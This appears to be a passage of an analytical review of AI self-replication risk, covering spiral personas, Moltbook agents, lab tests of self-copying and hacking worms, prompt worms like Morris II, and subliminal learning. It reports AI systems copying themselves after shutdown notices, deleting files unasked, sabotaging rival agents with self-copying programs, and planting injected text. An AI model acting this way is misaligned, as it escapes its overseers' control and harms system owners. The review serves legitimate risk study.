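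Some of the messages read like plans to spread. Lopez decoded a conversation between two personas in base64, a simple encoding that their users probably couldn't read. She quotes one message in CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, a follow-up article from March 2026. The message set a schedule of three short posts a day on X, one Reddit comment a day and two articles a week. New recruits were to begin by pasting a seed into several AI systems and reporting back. Lopez doesn't report that anyone followed the schedule.

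According to the follow-up, personas began to direct a project in about 30% of cases, which is a lot given how much work a project takes. But she doesn't say how many cases she counted, and the figure leaves out people who kept their personas private. She alone decided which accounts to include. She ordered the stages partly to make the story clearer, and says their timing varied a lot.

The missing control group matters most for her list of who was vulnerable. On her list, the strongest predictors seemed to be heavy use of cannabis or psychedelics, mental illness or brain injury, and an interest in mysticism. Without a comparison with similar Reddit users who had no such persona, we can't tell whether these traits raised the risk or are just common in the forums she searched.

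*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) analysed 391,562 messages from the private chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking. The public posts therefore seem to match what some chatbots write in private. The participants were selected because they reported harm, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary users, and the study didn't measure spread.

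### Contagion or a common source

Similar spiral personas could have appeared in many users' conversations around the same time because they spread from one user to another or because the users were all talking to the same model. The second explanation seems at least partly right, with GPT-4o as the common source.

Lopez thinks an update to GPT-4o on 27 March 2025 was the main trigger for the rise of these personas, since the rise began too early for the notoriously flattering version of 28 April to have caused it. After OpenAI retired the model on 7 August, about half of the accounts she was tracking stopped posting about spirals. She reports in the CivAI article that the personas usually appeared without a seed, and that GPT-4o would start to talk about spirals with little encouragement. Some users were upset to find that strangers had posted "their" insights, which suggests that the users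 had arrived at these ideas separately. One reader pointed to similar themes in text that a much older model, Llama 2 70B, had written in 2023.

Another reader compared seeds to prions, misfolded proteins that cause other proteins to misfold. A prion passes on very little information, because the other protein could already take the misfolded shape. A seed may likewise set off something already in the model. Spores are a clearer case of copying, because they carry the details of one persona to a model that would not have produced it by chance.

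The pattern takes hold more easily in some models than in others. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) describes SpiralBench, a test in which one language model plays a user and another plays the assistant for 20 turns. The conversations start from 30 prompts, some about spirals or AI consciousness. In the summer of 2025, ChatGPT-5 flattered and escalated much less than GPT-4o and pushed back more.

Nobody has measured the reproduction number (R) of spiral personas, the average number of new cases each case causes, but we can roughly estimate what it would take for them to spread by contagion alone. If only the 30% of users with projects pass the pattern on, each of them would have to start more than 3.3 new cases for R to exceed 1. If a seed works half the time, each of these users would have to get about seven people who don't already have such a persona to try it. That could happen in a busy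 forum, but most people who try seeds there may already have a persona.

After OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users campaigned for its return, and the company restored it within days. An OpenAI employee remarked that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages asking for it back. Lopez wonders whether the model's return was only luck. The users' grief seems enough to explain the campaign, since many of them felt that a friend had died. Those who used GPT-4o for all their writing would have used it for their complaints too.

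### Parasites, or people trying to help

Lopez calls the relationship parasitic when the persona harms its user, most often by reinforcing false beliefs. A reader, nostalgebraist, objected that the users' own beliefs explain their behaviour. The users think a sentient being is in trouble, and they post its words because they believe this will help. On this reading, they are misguided altruists. Calling them hosts would be like describing Christianity as a text that makes people build large halls and read it aloud, without mentioning that Christians think it is true.

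Lopez replied that a parasite's host may be willing. An ant infected with a fungus that controls its behaviour might feel happy and want to share the feeling, but the fungus would still be a parasite. She also thinks altruism is only part of the motive, because the personas tell users they are special for being present at the start of a new era. Other readers suspected that many users already had an inflated sense of their own importance, which the chatbot strengthened.

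The two readings are more compatible than this exchange suggests. Altruism explains why a person copies the text, and the parasite view explains which texts become common. But nostalgebraist is right that the parasite view predicts little unless it includes the users' beliefs, which determine what they pass on. On the altruistic reading, the users show the clearest goal-directed behaviour. They want the persona to continue, and they find another model when a company withdraws the first.

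It is unclear whether the personas spread deliberately. Lopez distinguishes "agentic" parasites, which do, from "emergent" ones, which have developed a pattern that happens to perpetuate itself. She thinks the emergent kind is more likely overall, though many individual cases look deliberate to her. As evidence of deliberate spread, she notes that the chatbot often seems to be the one to suggest moving to another company's model. One would expect this kind of flexibility from a system with a goal.

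This evidence deserves less weight for two reasons. First, a model playing an AI that fears being erased would suggest making a backup, because characters like that do so in stories. Second, a persona that never asks anyone to post its words is unlikely to appear on Reddit, so a search of public posts will mostly find personas that do ask. Such a search would make requests to be copied look typical even if chatbots produced them only rarely and at random.

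Asking the personas about themselves doesn't help much. One user spent six months believing that a chatbot might be conscious, until a newer model challenged the idea. The first chatbot then wrote that it had only been trying to please. Lopez suspects that it wrote this to please as well.

### Predictions from parasitology

In *Persona Parasitology* (February 2026), Raymond Douglas tries to draw testable predictions from the comparison with parasites. Douglas sees the persona as only a symptom of the underlying idea, so the predictions depend on how the idea spreads.

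Training data is the most worrying route in this account. A user who uploads a manifesto may influence models that companies train a year later. Once the text is online, the idea can spread without that user, so nothing in this route favors ideas that keep the user well. This route doesn't require a plan, because companies may collect the manifesto along with other online text, but Lopez found that many manifestos were explicitly meant to reach future models this way.

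Douglas made four predictions, the first of them for late 2026:

| Prediction | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Distinct strains will develop for different routes, such as private relationships and public posting | No study comparing strains found. Projects in 2025 often combined several routes |
| Features that help the idea spread, such as a wish for continuity, will persist, while symbols such as spirals drift | Lopez still described spirals and alchemical symbols in March 2026, but largely from 2025 posts |
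| If companies suppress the personas, versions that evade the measures will appear within months | Users moved personas to other models, but about half of the tracked accounts went quiet after GPT-4o's retirement |
| Very mild and very harmful cases will both persist, while those in between become rarer | No representative data found |

Douglas considered the first prediction the easiest to refute. It would count against the parasite view if the personas still had the same look, audience and dynamics in late 2026, or if individual personas commonly used several routes. The deadline has arrived, but the data needed to judge the prediction are not available. The evidence so far is slightly unfavourable, because a strongly selected replicator should have survived the loss of one model better.

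The ideas could have replicated even if the prediction fails. Douglas notes that if each generation takes days or weeks and few people are affected, there may have been too few generations for strains to separate. Ideas also mix much more freely than the genes of most parasites. Companies replace the host models every few months, which may wipe out a strain before it specialises.

### Who was posting on Moltbook?

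Moltbook is a Reddit-like site that was meant for AI agents to use without human involvement. Most of the agents run on OpenClaw, and a scheduled "heartbeat" prompts each one every few hours to read and perhaps post. Within days of the site's opening on 28 January 2026, agents appeared to be discussing their own consciousness, founding a lobster-themed religion called Crustafarianism and declaring humanity obsolete.

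Much of this was staged. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collects the early investigations. The security company Wiz found an unprotected database showing that about 17,000 human accounts were behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents. Reporters at 404 Media found that anyone could use the same flaw to post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute traced several of the most widely shared screenshots to marketing accounts or to posts that never existed.

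Li then tried to estimate how many agents were posting by themselves. An agent that follows its heartbeat should post at regular intervals, while a person who tells it to post will interrupt the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the time between an agent's posts:

CoV = standard deviation of the intervals / average interval

For example, gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a CoV of about 0.2. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 12 and 3.7 hours have the same average but a CoV above 1. Li counted agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest fell in between.

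These figures are less reliable than they look. An agent may post irregularly because its owner's laptop is off, and a person can schedule fake posts at perfectly regular times. The classification also showed no relation to promotional language or to the characteristics of the owners' accounts, so Li relies mainly on a 44-hour shutdown to validate it. Agents had to log in again afterwards, and 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li attributes this to regular agents having to wait for their owners to notice the outage. But regular agents made up an unusually large share of posters over the first few days, and Li attributes that to their needing no manual reconfiguration, which contradicts the first explanation.

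*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a very different estimate, that people steered only 15 to 20% of active posters. This estimate is based on posting patterns and what profiles disclosed, so it would have missed owners who hid their involvement. The true share is unknown and depends on what counts as steering. In *When Agents Talk*, 10a Labs (2026) points out that people write the files that set every agent's personality, interests and posting rules, and calls the result "delegated agency".

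Li also traced six famous themes to the first agents that posted about them, and none had begun with a clearly autonomous agent. This is weak evidence of human involvement, because Li could classify the timing of only four of the first posters. With 15.3% of agents counted as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time (0.847⁴ ≈ 0.51). One theme, agents' habit of writing about "my human", came from the site's own instructions. The anti-human manifestos are better evidence of human involvement, because they fell from 0.43% of posts to 0.06% after owners had to log their agents in again, though interest in them may have been fading anyway.

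The replies matter more than the origins for the question of spread. About 91% of the posts and comments on these themes were new top-level posts, so agents were mostly not picking the themes up in conversation. The influence of an opening post also faded quickly. After one level of reply, about 30% remained in threads started by human-influenced agents (a half-life of 0.58 levels) and about 38% in threads started by autonomous agents. These percentages aren't reproduction numbers, since one post can draw many replies, but they show little sign that the spread of ideas between agents was self-sustaining.

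Spam was far more successful. Automated posts for creating cryptocurrency tokens made up 58% of the sample in *When AI Agents Teach Each Other*. 10a Labs found campaigns that reached about 5,000 posts in one minute. Ordinary scripts can do this, and their operators want money or attention, so the volume of copied text on Moltbook is very weak evidence of what agents do unprompted.

Moltbook showed how easily hostile text can reach agents. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts, about 1.5%, as malicious. Some contained instructions for agents to hand over passwords, run commands on their owners' computers or install untrusted add-ons. These figures measure how many malicious posts agents could read, but estimating R also requires knowing how many agents obeyed them.

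There were also many potential hosts outside Moltbook. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) reports that faulty settings and software flaws let attackers take control of OpenClaw systems in several countries. The Slammer worm spread among only about 75,000 vulnerable machines, although they all shared a flaw that a single message could exploit.

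### Copying an agent without its model

The essay *Personality self-replicators* appeared in March 2026, while people were still debating which Moltbook posts were real. It argues that the risk of spread doesn't depend on the answer. A chain letter can circulate because people pass it on, even if the good luck it promises never comes. Similarly, an agent's files can spread whether or not the agent means anything it writes, as long as something keeps copying them and starting the copies.

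The argument is right about sincerity, but it matters who does the copying. If a person posted a message that seemed to show an agent planning its escape, the message isn't evidence that the agent would copy itself without help.

Copying an agent's small text files is enough to spread its persona, because an agent reads its personality, values and style from its SOUL.md file at the start of every session, according to Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*. Agents also write down what they learn, so copies can diverge, and selection can then favour the ones that spread best.

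*Personality self-replicators* treats the combination of easy copying and adaptability as new. A computer virus copies itself easily but can't work around an unexpected obstacle, and a spiral persona needs people to spread it. An OpenClaw-like agent could copy itself easily and look for another server if a company closed its account. Agency would make a real difference to R in this case, although the agent's goal could be as ordinary as following its owner's instruction to keep a backup running.

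Readers raised several practical objections, starting with cost. An agent needs a capable model to work well over long periods, and companies charge for each use. *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?* describes a hypothetical agent with $50 that wins a $40 programming job. If the job uses $30 worth of computing (an invented figure), the agent keeps $10, and after five such jobs it can give a copy the same $50 start. If the job uses $45 worth, the agent loses $5 each time and eventually runs out of money. Replication therefore depends on a fairly narrow profit margin, unless the agent steals, gets donations or uses its owner's credit card.

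In early 2026, the strongest objection was probably that agents were too passive to spread. A reader who ran an OpenClaw agent for research found that it would not act without asking for permission, and that half the time it checked in even before doing what it was told. An agent that never tries to copy itself has an R of zero, however easy copying is. The reader expected this protection to last six to nine months, until people could run equally capable open-weight models with the safety training removed. That time has now passed, and open-weight models have improved a great deal. An owner can also tell an agent to replicate, and *Personality self-replicators* mentions a project, Automaton, whose creator wanted to release agents that do so.

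Other readers thought that runaway agents would be easy to trace, since cryptocurrency payments leave a public record and a large population of agents would generate a lot of traffic. The reply was that model providers already process tens of trillions of tokens a day, so an agent that tried to blend in could be hard to spot. Even so, hosting companies can close servers, model providers can refuse requests, and payment companies can block accounts. In early 2026, only a few companies offered models good enough to run such agents, which gave them a lot of power to stop an outbreak.

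A single shutdown may not stop software that spreads. In 2021, police in eight countries seized servers and made arrests to stop Emotet, a widespread malicious program, but it was spreading again within a year. Even so, the essay's author put the chance of serious harm from self-replicating agents in 2026 below 20%, excluding scams that people start.

### Has it happened yet?

There is no confirmed case of an AI agent spreading from computer to computer outside a test without people directing it. But agents have done harm without copying themselves. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the plotting software matplotlib, and accused him of prejudice. Shambaugh described it as an attempt to bully its way into the software. The programmer Simon Willison reported that the agent later posted an apology but carried on in other projects, and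 that it wasn't clear whether its owner was paying attention.

The closest reports of self-copying come from tests. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its GPT-Red system had found instructions that agents copied into their own emails and files, where other agents could read them. OpenAI saw no effects outside its simulations (Cross, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, 2026). In October, Anthropic researchers warned that small models might be able to copy themselves onto cheap internet-connected devices within months. Critics objected that the experiments were simplified and that the controlling model ran elsewhere (The Dispute Index, *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics*, 2026).

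A few runaway agents could still be operating unnoticed. Unless one broke the law or visibly harmed someone, it would look like any other web application that sends requests to a language model. A large outbreak would be much easier to notice, because somebody would have to pay for all those requests.

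## Laboratory tests of AI systems that copy themselves

An AI agent that spread outside a laboratory would have to pay for its computers or steal them. In a laboratory, researchers can provide the computers and see whether the agent copies itself onto them. In most of these tests, they have told the agent to copy itself. An agent that succeeds after being told to has given good evidence that it can copy itself, but hardly any evidence that it would do so without an instruction.

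### Copying on request

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested 32 AI systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025). Each system combined an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, with a simple program that let the model run commands. A closed model would not have been suitable, because a copy of the system would still depend on the servers of the company running the model.

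The researchers told each system to "replicate yourself as a new running instance" and gave it login details for a second machine capable of running the model. The system had to log in, transfer its weights and program files, install missing software and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success only if the copy answered a greeting and could run without the original. The researchers didn't give the system a list of steps, but its files included a script for starting its model, so to start the copy it only had to find the script and get it to work.

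Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten attempts. The best succeeded seven times, and one with only about 14 billion weights succeeded three times. Systems with higher scores on general tests tended to do better (correlation 0.69). Some of the 21 systems that never succeeded may still be able to, since a system that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing ten times in a row.

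OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested stronger models on similar tasks and found that the models completed only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspect that those tests didn't bring out the models' full abilities, but the companies hadn't published enough about their methods for anyone to check.

One of the most successful systems also copied itself when the researchers made the second machine less suitable. When the disk was too full, for example, it deleted existing files. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, so this is a small example of copying causing harm as a side effect.

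The researchers also describe a run in which they didn't explicitly ask for a copy. They gave the system an upgrade notice and told it to "try to maintain the system's persistent operation" and preserve ongoing processes. According to the notice, the old version would shut down permanently because it might replicate itself. The system then copied itself to another server. This fits the claim by Müller and colleagues that AI systems have copied themselves without explicit instruction. But the researchers had supplied the goal of staying in operation, and the notice had mentioned self-replication, so the system had to come up with little on its own.

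In a further test, researchers told the system to prevent anyone from killing its process, and it set up a background program that restarted the process. This is weaker evidence of self-preservation than the shutdown tests described earlier, in which nobody had asked the models to resist.

### Testing the parts separately

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the parts of self-replication separately in RepliBench, published in 2025. Black, Stickland and colleagues wrote 86 tasks in 20 groups, which cover obtaining resources, getting a model's weights off the system that stores them, setting up copies on other computers, and staying there for long periods. The researchers supplied the goal in each task. They tested five leading models and concluded that these models could do many of the parts but did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication.

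AISI tested seven models and found that the best were consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example from the websites of companies that rent it out, but struggled to set up copies of themselves and to keep their access. In one of the harder tasks, an agent must deploy copies of itself across a network, and each copy must then be able to do the same.

AISI doesn't claim that a model which passed every task could replicate from start to finish. Small failure rates add up over a long task. If replication takes 20 steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, its chance of getting through all of them is

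0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

This assumes that the steps are independent and that one mistake ends the attempt. An agent that notices its mistakes and tries again can do much better, so persistence may matter as much as skill at any single step.

RepliBench and the Fudan tests contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. A system can be good at copying itself onto a machine someone has prepared for it but unable to obtain one itself, keep it and avoid removal.

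### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Palisade Research's *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* reported a test in which agents had no password for the target machine. Each agent had to find a security flaw in a website running on the machine, use the flaw to gain access, and start a working copy of itself, including its prompt and the program around the model.

According to the website Live in the Future, the researchers explicitly told the agents to replicate, and the software approved the agents' commands without human review. The targets also made the task easier, because they had powerful hardware and flaws that a competent administrator would have fixed.

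| Model that broke in | Model it installed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | A Qwen model, as a stand-in | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | A Qwen model, as a stand-in | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own weights | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Its own weights | 6 to 19% |

Most of the headlines were about the 81% success rate. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reported that it had risen from 6% within a year. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* explains that this rise was for Anthropic's models, while the rate for OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%.

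These figures show rapid improvement in hacking and installing software, but Claude and GPT did not copy themselves. Their weights are on their developers' servers, so the researchers had them install an open-weight Qwen model instead.

After the first generation, the reproduction number depends on the stand-in model that Opus installs, and Opus's own skill only affects how many lines get started. If Opus and each copy made four attempts against targets as weak as these, Opus would start an average of 3.2 copies (4 × 0.81), all running on Qwen. If those copies succeeded 33% of the time, each would start about 1.3 more, and the line could grow. At 6%, each would start only about 0.24, and the line would soon die out.

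Qwen replicated in the full sense, and successful copies then attacked new targets. In *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*, Min (2026) quotes the researchers' conclusion that autonomous self-replication "is no longer hypothetical". That seems right for open-weight models, at least when someone tells them to replicate and the targets are easy.

### A worm that works out its own attacks

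The worm that CleverHans Lab built had to find its own way through a network. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) released it into an isolated network of 33 machines, including servers, Windows computers and smart devices. They had given the machines common security weaknesses. They did 15 runs, each lasting seven days without human help.

The worm consists of an open-weight model, small enough to run on a single graphics processor, and a program that directs it. When the worm took over a machine with a suitable processor, it installed both. Machines too weak to run the model could still extend the worm's reach. The worm installed only the program on them, and the program sent queries to a model on a previously infected machine.

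On average, the worm identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It typically reached about five generations, and seven at most. It copied itself to about 88% of the machines it controlled, so breaking in was harder than copying.

We can use these figures for a rough estimate of R. If every copy had produced 1.5 new ones, five generations would have added

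1.5 + 1.5² + 1.5³ + 1.5⁴ + 1.5⁵ ≈ 20 copies

which is close to the average result. Real growth would have been less regular, with R falling as the worm ran out of new machines. R would also be lower on a network where people were looking for copies and removing them, as nobody was here. On the other hand, the researchers deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide.

Unlike SQL Slammer, this worm could try a different approach if the first one failed. It exploited three weaknesses that became public after its model's training ended, because it could read the published warnings. Fixing one flaw would therefore not protect a machine from every copy of the worm.

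The researchers supplied the goal and much of the skill. Their program divided the work into stages, recorded what the worm had discovered, and gave the model technical information when it needed it. Guan and colleagues argue that small models already reason well enough for such attacks and mainly lack knowledge, which a program can provide. Their results support this, but the tests measured the combined ability of the model and the program. Earlier tests may have found small models harmless partly because the software around them was worse.

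The worm's agency helped it spread, but the wish for it to spread belonged to the researchers.

### Small models on cheap devices

A worm like this still needs some machines that can run its model, and powerful machines are fairly rare. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, investigated whether cheap household devices would be enough. They work at Anthropic, on a team that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

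*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes an initial test that split a model with 26 billion weights across 15 television boxes, which cost about $55 each. None of the boxes had enough memory to hold the model alone. The model worked, but it produced only 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, a 300-token answer takes about 13 minutes, and an agent that needed 100 such answers to set up a copy would take most of a day.

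In another test, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. The test measured whether the model could adapt to unfamiliar devices, which ordinary worms can't do. It didn't involve breaking into the devices or spreading from one to the next.

For the spreading test, the researchers used eight cloud computers that behaved like Android devices. They placed an AI worm on one and told it to copy itself to the others and set up a working model on each. The devices required no password. Of the open-weight models, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Much smaller models, with 30 billion weights or fewer, could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they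 keep improving at their past rate.

Saxton's own experiment shows the kind of mistake that small models make. He put a model with one billion weights on the cheap computer that runs his lights, and gave it a list of three devices it was allowed to control. The model wasn't connected to anything. It answered quickly and followed most of his rules, but then produced a command to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and doesn't exist. Over a long series of steps, one confident error like this could stop replication.

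Copies may help later copies avoid such errors. In *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, Nolan (2026) reports that small models succeeded at the setup task 45% of the time in the first generation, and as much as 84% of the time in later generations when they left notes for their successors. Unlike the offspring of von Neumann's automaton, these copies inherit what earlier copies learned, so they could adapt over generations without relying on beneficial copying errors.

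Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become about two million in nine weeks. Unlike Slammer, such a worm would leave people time to respond. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, notes that internet providers might also spot the large files moving between devices that don't normally communicate. However, the worm would have no central server to switch off.

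Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux software project, wrote that the experiment "was engineered to succeed" and that "even then, it failed to demonstrate the headline." He objected that Anthropic's own software launched the programs, that the researchers told them to spread, and that access to the targets was open.

These points, and the objection in The Dispute Index that the controlling model ran elsewhere, are good reasons not to treat the spreading test as a demonstration of a worm that could survive on television boxes. Zhou and Freeman themselves call the results an upper bound and write that "we don't yet have a full rogue replicator". They tested the hardware, the setup and the spread separately, and nobody has yet shown a small model doing all of it on real devices.

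### Copying that nobody asked for

In August 2026, Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* described self-copying programs that no one had requested. Researchers started three agents with the same Claude model and told each to rewrite the same piece of software in a different programming language, so they couldn't all succeed. At first, none had information about the others.

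The agents soon concluded that somebody was deliberately obstructing them, and they began to sabotage one another. They locked rivals out of their accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down the rivals' work. Some disguised their own code as another agent's. The sabotage became more aggressive and included malicious programs that copied themselves.

The replicators were small programs, much more like the Morris worm than an escaped model. The agents had not copied their own weights, prompts or notes. The programs served the assigned task, because a program that keeps reappearing is hard for a rival to remove. If the agents had valued copying for its own sake, they would probably have kept the programs running after the conflict ended. Instead, in many of the runs where they made peace, they apologised, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in.

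How the fights ended depended on the model. Over 120 runs for each model, 98% of those with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce, whereas most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not end within the four hours. More capable models were not always gentler during the fights, since Mythos agents sometimes locked the others out before negotiating. Anthropic doesn't report how many runs involved self-copying programs, so we can't calculate a rate of self-copying from these results.

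The experiment gives some support to a fairly modest version of Hinton's view that agents will adopt sub-goals nobody gave them. The agents were protecting their work, and there was no sign that they cared about their own survival. The conflicting instructions also seem to have mattered. When Anthropic had swarms of up to 80 agents build a game together, it reported poor coordination but no comparable sabotage.

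Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same choices. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of the shared code the same name. If a situation leads one agent to release a self-copying program, it could well lead thousands of others to do so on the same day.

### Prompts that models pass on

Language models can also help spread things that have no goals, such as a piece of text or an image. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi created a self-copying prompt called Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm. Their messages led AI email assistants to repeat the prompt in their replies, where it could affect the next assistant. The prompt could also make an assistant leak personal information or send spam. The same year, Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in pairs, and a single doctored image spread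 to nearly all of them.

In these experiments, the researchers designed the text or image prompt to spread, and the models copied it. The prompt is not an agent, although the model may be. The model both follows the prompt's instructions and copies its text, as von Neumann's automaton both follows and copies its description.

Later work studies agents with lasting memories rather than single replies. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) examines text that spreads through the files agents keep. An agent, unlike most programs, may treat the text of a document it opens as an instruction. If it then saves that text where it or another agent will read it later, the text can outlast the conversation it arrived in. The paper describes an automated way to find where such text can enter different agent systems, and considers text that still works after an agent has summarised it.

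OpenAI's GPT-Red also found self-copying prompts by automated search, so a person doesn't have to write each one. Like the programs in Tierra, an effective prompt could emerge from a process that tries many variants and keeps those that work. Unlike in Tierra, somebody set up this search to look for harmful text.

### Traits that pass through training data

Models can even pass on traits through text that seems unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues told a model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out everything except the numbers and trained another copy of the original model on them. That copy named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before the training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

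In a similar experiment, one model passed on a tendency to give malicious answers to another, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The effect mostly disappeared when the two models started from different weights, which suggests that the lists didn't contain hidden information about owls that any model could learn.

Some simple mathematics helps explain it. Call the model that writes the numbers the teacher and the one that learns from them the student. Suppose the teacher differs from the original model by a small change in its weights, Δ_T. Its outputs then change by about JΔ_T, where J records how strongly each output depends on each weight. One small step of training the student to match those outputs changes the student's weights by

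Δ_S = c · JᵀJΔ_T

where c is a small positive number. To see whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction, we can multiply the two changes:

Δ_S · Δ_T = c · ‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student can't move away from the teacher, and it usually moves at least slightly closer. This holds whatever the text is about. If the student had started from different weights, its J would differ and the result would no longer follow. Cloud and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a single small step, though real training takes many larger ones.

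A trait that passes from one model to another in this way isn't yet a self-sustaining replicator. It would also have to survive when developers trained a third model on the second one's output, and so on. Such chains are possible because developers often train models on text that other models wrote. The trait could spread without the trait or the numbers having a goal, and without the developers knowing that the trait existed. Filtering the text for suspicious content might not stop it.

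### Ability, inclination and instruction

A system's ability to copy itself is how often it succeeds when it tries. Its inclination is how often it tries when nobody has told it to. For any given task,

P(copies itself) = P(tries) × P(succeeds if it tries)

An AI agent that is told to copy itself will almost always try, so a test that includes this instruction measures only how often the agent succeeds when it tries. Suppose an agent succeeded in 81% of its attempts but tried without being told to in only one of every 10,000 tasks. A company that ran a million tasks a day would still have about 81 unplanned copies a day. If the agent never tried without being told to, there would be no unplanned copies, however capable it was.

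| Test | Source of the goal to copy | What the test measured |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues, main test | Researchers' instruction | Ability, with a login and a suitable machine supplied |
| Pan and colleagues, upgrade notice | Researchers' instruction to keep operating | Inclination, but with heavy prompting |
| RepliBench | Researchers' instructions | Ability at separate parts of the process |
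| Palisade Research | Researchers' instruction | Ability against weak targets, with a stand-in for closed models |
| Guan and colleagues | Researchers, through the worm's program | Ability of a model and its program together |
| Zhou and Freeman | Researchers' instruction | Ability, with open access to the targets |
| Anthropic, conflicting tasks | Agents, as a means to their assigned tasks | Inclination to release self-copying programs |
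| Self-copying prompts | The people or search process that produced the text | How readily models obey an instruction to pass it on |
| Subliminal learning | None | Whether a trait passes to a new model |

The tests provide a lot of evidence about whether AI systems can copy themselves, but very little about whether they are inclined to. To measure inclination better, researchers could give agents ordinary work, access to their own weights and some spare machines, without mentioning copying. They could then compare how often agents copy themselves when a copy would help with the task and when it would be useless. Copying when it would be useless would be much stronger evidence that the model has a goal of its own than anything in these tests.

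A model with no inclination to copy itself could still spread widely after a person instructs it to once. In Palisade Research's test, the agents copied their prompt along with the model, so every new copy received the instruction to replicate.

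## Expert estimates and arguments about how much agency adds to the harm

Laboratory tests can measure how often an AI system copies itself, but not how much damage an outbreak would do. The most detailed damage estimates are for worms that follow a fixed program once someone releases them. These estimates provide a baseline for judging how much harm agency would add.

### A survey about worms without agency

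In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a nonprofit research organisation, asked how much more damage worms would do if AI helped people write them. They considered only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data, and excluded worms that act as agents and change their own code after release. In their scenario, the AI doesn't travel with the worm.

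Their main precedents are two worms from 2017, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry encrypted files and demanded ransoms, apparently to raise money for North Korea, and NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion and NotPetya about $10 billion. Both worms relied on attack code that the US National Security Agency had written and a group called the Shadow Brokers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti use the term "elite exploit" for code like this, which takes control of a machine without any action by its user and works on more than ten million systems. They argue that the main reason less skilled hackers no longer launch major worms is that they can't write such exploits.

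In a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute, cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) compared two versions of 2026. In one, AI made no further progress. In the other, a model that anyone could download without safeguards let a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers write an elite exploit with three months of full-time work.

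| Median answer for 2026 | No further AI progress | Wide access to the capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack costing $10 billion or more, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The estimated chance of a very costly attack roughly tripled, and expected damage rose two- to fivefold. But only thirteen superforecasters and eight experts answered the first round in mid-2025, and only four experts answered the second. Halstead and Righetti recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

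They also find the damage figures for a world without further AI progress implausibly high. Only two worms of this kind caused at least $1 billion in damage between 2009 and 2025, for an average of roughly $1 billion a year. The relative increases may be more reliable than the dollar amounts, since someone who overestimates damage will probably do so in both scenarios.

As a check, Halstead and Righetti built a simple model that breaks the risk into parts. For each class of attacker i, from hobbyists to leading states, they multiplied the chance that it could launch such a worm by the chance that it would want to:

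pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

P(at least one attack) = 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ)

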